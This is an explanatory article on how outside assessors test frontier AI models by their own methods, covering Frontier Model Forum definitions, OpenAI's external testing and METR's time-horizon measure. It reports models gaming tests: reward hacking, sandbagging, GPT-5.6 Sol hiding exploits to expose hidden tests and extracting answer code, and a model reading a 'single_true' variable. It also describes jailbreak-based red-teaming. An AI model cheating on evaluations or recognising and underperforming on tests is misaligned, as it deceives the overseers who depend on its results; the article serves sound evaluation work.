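# Open-ended assessment of AI models by assessors using their own methods

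## What open-ended assessment means

In an open-ended assessment of an AI model, the assessors decide for themselves how to test it. The company that built the model gives them access and perhaps some documents, but it does not write the questions, choose the tasks or set the scoring. The term comes from *Third-Party Assessments*, a technical report published on 4 August 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Section 3.1 defines open-ended assessment as work in which outside parties typically apply their own methods, "developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor", to test a model's capabilities and safety properties.

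The assessor's discretion covers only the method. She may be free to design any test and still depend on the developer for which version of the model she tests, how many weeks she has and whether she can publish. "Capabilities" are what the model can do when someone tries hard to make it, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software. "Safety properties" concern how it behaves and whether its protections hold. The Forum mentions tests of how a model responds to ambiguous instructions or handles long-term plans.

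### How a developer tests its own models

Developers test their own models first, and most outside assessment makes sense only in relation to that testing. Several large developers have published frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that list the abilities they would consider unacceptable in a model without safeguards. Testing under these frameworks usually has two stages.

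The first stage is the capability assessment. The developer sets a threshold in advance, for instance the ability to give someone with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon, and an internal team tests whether the model has reached it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to test this. The least demanding is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the team can usually stop there. Otherwise, the team can pick a step that experts think holds attackers back, such as hands-on laboratory work, and test whether the model removes that bottleneck. It can also simulate the threat by having novices attempt a core sequence of the steps, some with the model and some without, and measuring how much the model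 raises their success rate.

A low score at this stage may mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused to answer, that the tester prompted it badly, or that it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Elicitation means drawing out the model's strongest performance, so that a low score points to a missing skill. Testers try better prompts, allow more computation for reasoning, train the model further on similar tasks, and use versions that refuse less. Much of this effort goes into the harness, also called scaffolding, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control logic through which the model carries out a task. A language model by itself produces only text. The harness runs the commands that the model writes, returns the output and lets the model try again, so the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

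The second stage, the mitigation assessment, applies to models that have crossed a threshold. The developer adds safeguards to the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes many kinds, including training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and checks on who may use the model. Testers try the safeguards one at a time to find weak ones, then together to find failures that appear only in combination. The developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At release, it reports its tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* was an early example.

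### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

Outsiders can contribute at either stage, and the Forum sorts their contributions into three functions.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, review whether those tests measure what they are meant to measure, or trace the argument from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough. In October 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests whether models can act autonomously, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR received the unredacted report and an internal team's draft review of it, sent Anthropic written questions, and interviewed key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment but did not build its own case.

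The Forum places open-ended assessment under robustness, which means testing safety claims by a different method. Engineers also call a model robust if it withstands odd or hostile inputs, but here the word describes the evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. OpenAI had its own biology tests, and SecureBio's benchmark gave it a second result from a test it had not designed.

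Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or staff that it lacks. For example, an experienced offensive-security specialist might contribute to the developer's internal assessment by judging whether a model's hacking skills would help in a real attack. Supplementation is less distinct from robustness than the Forum's headings suggest, because the Forum also lists new methods among what supplementing experts bring. A biologist could invent the same test in either role, but as a supplementing expert she would help the developer reach its conclusion, while as an open-ended assessor she would reach her own.

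Rerunning a developer's test is simpler than using a different method, but it repeats the original test's mistakes. Suppose a developer's biology test covers textbook knowledge of pathogens but leaves out the troubleshooting of failed experiments. An outsider who reruns it will get the same score and still learn nothing about troubleshooting. A reviewer may spot the gap but can only recommend that the developer fill it. An assessor who brings her own troubleshooting test can measure the missing skill. If her results agree with the developer's, the agreement is stronger evidence than a successful replication would be, since two different tests are less likely to share a flaw. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the two tests may have used different prompts, a different harness or a different snapshot of the model. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that outside methods vary in quality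 and that results are difficult to compare while the field lacks technical standards.

The Forum lists adversarial testing alongside open-ended assessment under robustness. In adversarial testing, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to get past the model's safeguards. The tester might use jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat refusal training), hold long conversations that gradually wear down the model's limits, or write a chemical compound in a notation that a filter may not catch. Adversarial testers, like open-ended assessors, usually choose their own techniques, but the two have different aims. An adversarial tester wants to know whether the safeguards break, and so needs a model with realistic safeguards switched on. An open-ended assessor may investigate anything about the model, including what it can do without safeguards, and a version with limited safety training can help with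 that.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Unlike an open-ended assessor, an auditor cannot start without a claim or a standard to check against. The Frontier Model Forum left audits out of its 2025 report. It announced a later publication that would map its three functions onto established testing and accreditation terms, but its *Publications* page did not list one in September 2026.

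### Two misreadings of "open-ended"

An assessment is open-ended when the assessors use their own methods, whether or not those methods are structured. Some open-ended assessments are fairly unstructured sessions with a chatbot, but others are as rigid as a school exam. METR, the Forum's first example of an open-ended assessor, runs models through a fixed suite of tasks with set scoring rules. This counts as open-ended because METR built the suite and chose to use it.

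Open-ended assessment is also confused with test questions that have free-form answers. Evaluators commonly call a question open-ended if the model has to write out an answer instead of picking an option. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's testing institute, UK AISI, uses the word for short question-and-answer sets, which a second language model grades against a rubric that experts wrote. It also uses the word for a style of probing in which the tester starts from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explores how far the model can achieve it. Neither use depends on who chose the test. A developer's suite may consist entirely of free-form questions, and a multiple-choice test would still be an open-ended assessment if an outside virologist wrote and selected it.

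### OpenAI's version, and a case where it preferred a review

In November 2025, OpenAI published a division of outside testing into three forms, which lines up fairly well with the Forum's. The first is independent evaluation, which OpenAI describes as "open-ended testing". Outside teams apply their own methods and make their own claim about a capability. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered long autonomous tasks, scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the model's overseers do not share), planning laboratory work, and offensive cybersecurity. The second form, methodology review, is a kind of confirmation. The third is expert probing, in which specialists try the model on problems from their field and answer a survey.

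Expert probing is hard to classify. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a model trained to answer any request, however harmful. The experts made up their own biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help a novice, compared with an expert like themselves. But OpenAI had framed the question and used the scores in its own assessment, so the exercise seems closer to supplementation.

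OpenAI chose a methodology review over open-ended testing for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It had found that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, stayed below its indicative thresholds for "High" capability in its default form. But anyone could download the model and retrain it, so OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes this experiment. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the experiment instead of running their own because, it argued, few groups outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure or expertise for training on that scale.

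METR (2025), one of the reviewers, published an account of the review. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned better elicitation or additional tests, bore on catastrophic risk, and was feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on an older model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR's table shows eight, plus one that METR considered partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

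Some of this was useful in ways that a new test would not have been. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, so that one test could plausibly determine whether a model was labeled "High". METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. OpenAI switched to a corrected version, because the earlier one had overestimated performance, and reran all the models. METR also asked what results would make a model "High". OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

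METR did not try to judge the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI's reason for preferring a review is fair for this experiment. The company hopes to use the same approach wherever access or infrastructure makes outside testing impractical, but the argument is weaker there because the developer controls the access.

### The assessors, and how the practice began

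Open-ended assessment before release goes back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. ARC ran GPT-4 in a simple loop, an early harness, that let the model execute code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The model was ineffective at the task in these preliminary experiments. However, ARC did not fine-tune the model or test the final version, and OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both.

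TIME reported that Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, had started ARC's evaluation team in 2022 because she felt a neutral third party should be developing such tests. The team left ARC in December 2023 and took the name METR. The field is still small. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, SecureBio in biology, and Irregular, a security company, in cyberattacks. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave. The UK and US governments also have teams. The UK AISI has been building its evaluation staff since November 2023, and changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US team is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

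All of these assessors work outside the companies whose models they test. The Frontier Model Forum says open-ended assessment "can also involve internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" of the teams that run capability assessments and mitigations, if those assessors also have "significant domain expertise in systemic risks". The Forum does not say how much independence is sufficient.

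## How an assessor's own methods differ from a developer's evaluation suite

Every evaluation requires someone to decide which harm to worry about, what the model would need to be able to do for that harm to occur, which tasks would reveal that ability, what harness and budget to allow, how to score the answers, what score should cause concern, and what the result means. A developer has usually made these choices before outside assessors get involved. In an open-ended assessment, the assessor can revisit any of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is useful for comparing the two approaches because it describes OpenAI's tests of its September 2026 model under the Preparedness Framework alongside the tests of several outside assessors.

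### From the harm to the verdict

Developers usually start from threat scenarios worked out with experts. OpenAI tracks three capability categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets "High" and "Critical" levels for them. In biology, High means the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Critical means, among other things, that it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. An assessor can start from a different harm or a more specific one. After models had attacked real open-source software projects, UK AISI wrote a new test for Astra. AISI simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on, and watched whether the model would attack outside projects. OpenAI had a similar worry, but its test used a decoy server inside the exercise.

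The next choice is a hypothesis that connects the harm to something testable. OpenAI's four High-level biology tests all assume that one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that comes only from doing the work. If that hypothesis is wrong, all four tests can be accurate and still miss the danger. SecureBio's assessment of Astra included a test called Advanced Screening Evasion, which scores strategies for getting past biosecurity screening (presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders). That test is based on a different hypothesis, that obtaining the material is a bottleneck. OpenAI has a question set that covers all five stages of creating a biological threat, so it may touch on this step, but none of OpenAI's eight current biology tests is devoted to it.

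Developers tend to keep their tasks fixed to compare one model with the next, but fixed tasks become less useful over time. In ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that training data inflated the score, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, recalled a different one and used it instead.

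Irregular chose tasks that are harder to memorise. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which gives the model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a security objective that graders can verify. Nobody plants a flaw or lays out a path to the goal. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any of the seven hardest. A stronger model could therefore still score higher. OpenAI used old vulnerabilities, but it also built a newer version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and had its own experts supervise attacks on real products.

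The harness and budget can also differ. For those supervised attacks, OpenAI used its own coding agent, Codex, with web access and up to 64 subagents. Irregular ran its challenges without public internet access. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" one that does not refuse and two with safeguards. An assessor who builds her own harness may find a way to use tools that the developer never tried, but if her harness is worse than the developer's, she may underestimate the model.

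The scoring rule alone can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions, and its threshold is the experts' consensus score of 80%. Astra scored well below that, at 63.33%, or 38 correct answers, partly because it refused many questions. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a conservative upper bound, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation. On the same answers, its rule would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%, which is also above the threshold.

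For the other three High-level biology tests, OpenAI set the threshold at roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert. The Critical-level tests ask for predictions of unpublished experimental results, such as how a mutation will change a protein's function. OpenAI acknowledges that thresholds for these tests are difficult to set, and it relied largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. An assessor may prefer not to set a threshold. Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty and reports how many the model solves at each level, while SecureBio compares a model with others it has tested. These results can show clearly how much a model has changed, but they do not translate directly into the "High" and "Critical" levels to which OpenAI's framework ties safeguards.

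OpenAI and the outside assessors each interpreted their own results. Astra passed three of the four High-level biology thresholds, and OpenAI thinks that two of those three tests may be saturated. As a precaution, it treated the model as High. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems. SecureBio gave one of Astra's answers full marks on both criteria of its screening test, which no model had achieved before, but its expert reviewers doubted that the strategy it described would be efficient or reliable in practice.

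### Why a different test adds evidence

Suppose that a model has a dangerous capability. A test misses it if the model fails the test anyway, perhaps because the tasks cover the wrong skill or the harness is poor. Let m₁ and m₂ be the probabilities that two tests miss, and let r be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

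The first term is the probability that both tests fail if they are independent. The second is the covariance of the two errors, which is the extra probability that the tests fail together. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so the covariance is r times that product. A yes-or-no event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)).

The table shows this calculation for two tests that each miss the capability 30% of the time. The last column assumes that the assessor initially saw a 50% chance that the model has the capability, and that neither test gives false positives. All the inputs are illustrative.

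| Error correlation r | Both tests miss | Belief that the model has the capability, after two tests find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 16% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |

After one test the belief would already have fallen to 23%. If r is 1, the second test adds nothing. Real replications do a little better, because rerunning a test often exposes implementation errors or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. But a replication still inherits any flaw in the test's design. OpenAI found such a flaw in a protein-binding test that it is now retiring. The model had to pick out which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Exactly one always did, and some earlier versions of Astra worked this out from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true".

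The formula also shows that a mediocre test can be worth having. If the first test misses 30% of the time and an independent second test misses half the time, both miss in 15% of cases. With a second test that misses only 30% of the time but has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, both miss in 19.5% of cases. An assessor who knows the developer's suite well can test for what it leaves out, and the correlation may then even be negative.

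Much of the correlation between assessors' and developers' results comes from shared tasks. The first of OpenAI's High-level biology tests consists of 322 virology questions supplied by SecureBio, apparently the same Virology Capabilities Test that SecureBio runs itself. If both report a high score, the second result is close to a replication of the first. A result from SecureBio's screening test, or from its test of whether an agent can reproduce published biological AI models, adds more information. Grading errors in a public benchmark also affect everyone who uses it. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, and reported this to the maintainer.

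Two teams that write entirely separate questions can also still use the same harness, or both assume that laboratory skill is the bottleneck. People who learned to evaluate models at the same few companies, as METR's founder did at OpenAI, may overlook the same things. Estimating r for a real pair of tests would be hard because it would require many models whose true capabilities are already known.

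### What free choice costs

A new method has no track record, and outsiders may struggle to judge its quality. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) argues that independent groups have more freedom to experiment, but that public bodies find it harder to check the quality of tests whose development they did not follow. The work is also expensive. Each group has to find specialists, write tasks and pay for computation, and several may solve the same problem separately.

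When assessors choose their own tasks, harness and scoring, their results are difficult to compare with a developer's. Even developers who test for the same risk report their results differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Each report included useful details that the others left out.

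### Telling a real disagreement from a difference in setup

Tests on UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, show how much a larger budget alone can improve performance. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step break-in to a company's network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts. In range tests that OpenAI cites in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

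If one assessor stops at 10 million tokens and calls a model weak, while another allows 100 million and calls it dangerous, they may still agree about how the model performs at each budget. To find out, they should first confirm that they tested the same snapshot with the same safeguards, and then each run the model at the other's budget. If the scores now match, the budget explains the difference. If not, they can exchange harnesses, and then score the same transcripts with both sets of rules. A gap that remains on the same tasks after these checks is probably a real disagreement, provided that it is larger than chance would produce. Two successes in ten attempts, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

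The assessor and the developer may still disagree about how much a real attacker would spend. For this reason, OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. Even a model that succeeds in one attempt out of five could be useful to an attacker who can afford five attempts and needs only one success.

For example, OpenAI reported a virology score of 63.11% for Astra after adjusting for refusals, while SecureBio reported 57.8%. If both used the same questions, as seems likely, OpenAI's raw score of 55.78% would become about 60% under SecureBio's rule. That would remove more than half of the gap, and the remaining two points or so could easily come from chance or a different version of the model.

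The results on hardened targets, meaning systems with strong security protections, are harder to reconcile. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into the official release of a browser after a total of 41 hours of work, and into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results appear to conflict on the point that separates Critical from lower levels in OpenAI's framework. Different test conditions may explain this, since OpenAI gave the model web access and dozens of subagents, and Irregular did not report how long its attempts ran or how many agents took part. The two may also mean different things by "hardened". If OpenAI and Irregular each tested the model on the other's targets, the results would show which explanation is right.

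### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI published its playbook on 29 May 2026 as advice to outside assessors. Its main recommendation is to match the harness to the claim. An assessor who wants to know the most a model can do should use the strongest harness and tools, and the largest budget, that a capable user would reasonably use. If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, she should describe the score as a lower bound. An assessor who wants to compare models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use the same harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. An assessor who wants to test safeguards should use the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary. UK AISI's testers did this with GPT-5.5. They found a universal jailbreak, one that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and then used Codex to build a harness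 that inserted it automatically throughout long tasks.

OpenAI also asks assessors to check for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, sandbagging and broken problems, such as tasks with missing files or wrong answer keys, and to report those checks. The checks can change how a result is read. METR roughly halved an estimate for GPT-5.4 after removing successes that came from reward hacking. Apollo found signs that GPT-5.5 recognised a sandbagging test as a test, which weakened a reassuring result. The playbook does not cover how to evaluate misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI says needs more work.

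OpenAI's most debatable request is that capability evaluators run its models at least once through Codex, as a "common floor", but there is a strong case for it. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which keeps the important parts of a long session as the model's context fills up. A small organisation may not have built that feature, and its low score would then reflect its own software. OpenAI also cites a test on the research benchmark CORE-Bench in which switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed both the scores and the costs. The request also runs against the bias one would expect, since a developer that wanted its model to look harmless would be happy with a weak harness.

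But the developer then sets part of the method. If the assessor uses only Codex, and Codex lacks a tool that a real attacker would add, she and OpenAI will both underestimate the model, which raises r in the formula. The baseline also takes time. Apollo had three days to test Astra's behaviour, and in a capability assessment that short, a required run would displace a test the assessor had chosen. The developer's influence on the method is more worrying when OpenAI suggests the open-source Codex CLI as a shared harness for comparing coding agents, because a harness built by one company may suit that company's models best.

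The Codex baseline seems reasonable if the assessor can also use her own harness and publish both results. A lower score with her harness would indicate that her elicitation is weak, and a higher score would show that OpenAI's baseline understates the model's capabilities. But if running the baseline uses up the whole budget, the assessment becomes much less open-ended.

### How much to standardise

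In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The network's ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. The document separates how a model generates its answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be comparable across models. Prompts and settings need to be identical for some purposes, but if a prompt works badly with one model, the result is weak evidence of what that model could do with a better prompt.

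The network also warns against adjusting prompts on the questions used for the final score, calling this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration and 70–80% for tuning, and leaving the remaining 20–30% untouched until the end. Otherwise an assessor may tune prompts to the quirks of a few questions and overestimate the model.

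The network also suggests checking that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies, since a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. This is sensible, but assessors should examine some of the results that match the published scores just as closely, because a mistake in their own testing can also produce a match.

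The document covers automated tests that already exist, which are only part of an open-ended assessor's work. It leaves out how to build new tests, interpret results, test agents or search for misbehaviour. An assessor who selects public benchmarks can follow most of it, but it is less useful for inventing a new kind of test. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will put particular emphasis on agents.

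Standards for running tests also leave open who should write the tests. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements: government institutes develop evaluations themselves; institutes hire experts to develop them jointly; institutes, companies or foundations fund independent groups to develop them; or companies develop their own. Companies have expertise and access to the models, but they also have an interest in favourable results, as may outside groups that depend on them for income.

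Under one proposal, the choice of who develops a particular test depends first on who is capable of it, then on who among them is fast and independent enough, and on whether a public body could detect a test that did not work. The proposal favours government institutes for tests involving detailed instructions on advanced biological weapons, because the work may require classified information. For studies of how much a model helps novices with unclassified information, it favours funding several outside groups, and perhaps also requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify. The reason for funding several groups is that nobody is sure which route to a weapon matters most, and one team's hypothesis may be wrong.

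This suggests standardising some choices more than others. Common rules for recording the budget, the model version and the treatment of refusals would make disagreements easier to settle and would restrict assessors little. A common list of harms, hypotheses and tasks would restrict them much more and give different assessors the same blind spots. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies state which evaluations they want, but warn that overconfident, specific expectations could discourage outside groups from experimenting beyond them.

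## Measuring capabilities with the assessor's own tasks

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI capability designed by an outside assessor, and METR has published enough of the method to follow it from start to finish. A score of 60% on a set of programming tasks means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring difficulty by how long a skilled person takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This differs from the time the model itself spends working, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

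### Collecting tasks and timing people

The first version of the suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from a collection of software tasks called HCAST and would take a person between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The rest were mostly eight-hour engineering problems from machine-learning research. A computer can score all of the tasks, so the suite leaves out work whose quality people would have to judge. By 2026, METR had expanded the suite to 228 tasks.

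METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks under the same instructions as the models. They had about five years' experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes.

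Failed attempts do not count towards the human time, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Some tasks had no usable time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and reports that 29% of the 228 tasks use experts' estimates instead of measured times.

The measured length of a task also depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some real issues from METR's own software. On such work, a job that takes a contractor 320 minutes would take a maintainer 18 to 64 minutes. METR therefore suggests reading "a two-hour task" as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. That is a good reason to distrust the absolute number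 of hours, but it matters less for comparing models, because METR measures all of them against the same human times.

### Running the model and scoring the results

When METR gets a new model, it first tries out harnesses on a small development set of tasks and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, within a limit on tokens and time. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but infrastructure breaks and tasks need repairs, so the process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

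METR counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task produces a score on a scale, METR sets a pass mark at about human level. For the eight-hour machine-learning problems, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. METR then looks for successes that the model did not earn. Suspicious transcripts are flagged by language models, keyword searches and staff, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

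Transcripts of failed runs are also useful because they show how a model fails, which a success rate does not. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of its failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. An assessor who knows that a model gives up early may be able to correct for it, for instance by changing the harness.

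### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the model's successes and failures. It fits a logistic curve to them:

P(success) = σ(β·(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is a measure of how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the equation means finding the h and β that best match the model's results. If t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability of success is one half. Each doubling of the task's length subtracts β from that expression. Kwa and colleagues write the same equation with a plain "log", and Nguyen and Fithian write an equivalent one with base 2. The base changes the size of β but not the horizon.

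For example, if a model has h = 320 minutes and β = 0.6, a task four times as long as its horizon is two doublings longer, so the model's chance of success is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The 80% horizon requires σ(x) = 0.8, so x = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The task must therefore be 1.386/0.6 ≈ 2.31 doublings shorter than 320 minutes, or about 64.5 minutes long. So a model with a 50% horizon of more than five hours would still fail one time in five on tasks of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.54 and 0.69.

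Many tasks come in families of similar problems, and a model that can solve one can often solve the others. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

METR uses a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in each model's horizon. It draws 10,000 artificial datasets by resampling task families, then tasks, then runs, and computes a 95% interval from the spread of the results. Much of the error is common to all models. For example, if the tasks of a certain length happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident about how fast horizons grow than about any one model's horizon. In their data, from 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months.

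A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere rises at close to the rate METR assumed. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects how to interpret the progress of older models, since the leading models of 2026 have horizons far longer than 30 minutes.

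### When the model cheats

Reviewers who find that a model cheated have to decide how to score the run. The time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours if runs with reward hacking counted as successes and about 5.7 hours if they counted as failures. These figures may be inexact, because they come from an AI-generated news item under the name of Smith that also wrongly describes the horizon as the time a model can work unattended.

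In June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

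The way cheating runs are scored matters a lot for long tasks. For example, if a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, it might succeed honestly four times, fail three times and cheat three times. Solving the curve for h with β = 0.6 then gives very different horizons depending on how the three cheating runs are scored. A real fit uses all the tasks, but METR found a similar pattern for Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | Estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
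|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | 10 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard the run | 57% | 22 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | 70% | 43 hours | over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting cheating as success treats finding an exploit as equivalent to doing the work, which might make sense in a hacking test but not in a test of software engineering. Discarding the runs assumes that the tasks on which the model cheats are otherwise typical. In this case, discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

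METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the strict scoring put Sol roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The choice of scoring therefore affects the ranking of models as well as the hours. METR also believes that task wording and the prompts in the harness influence how often a model cheats. Closing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks would probably be better than arguing about the scoring, but an assessor may not have time before the model's release.

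### Where the suite runs out

Even if every run had been honest, METR could not have measured a horizon of 71 hours well. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the suite has to include tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, or the estimate has no upper bound. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that more of the human times for the long tasks are guesses. In May 2026, METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

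Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing a single 40-hour task would take around 160 hours, and some attempts would fail.

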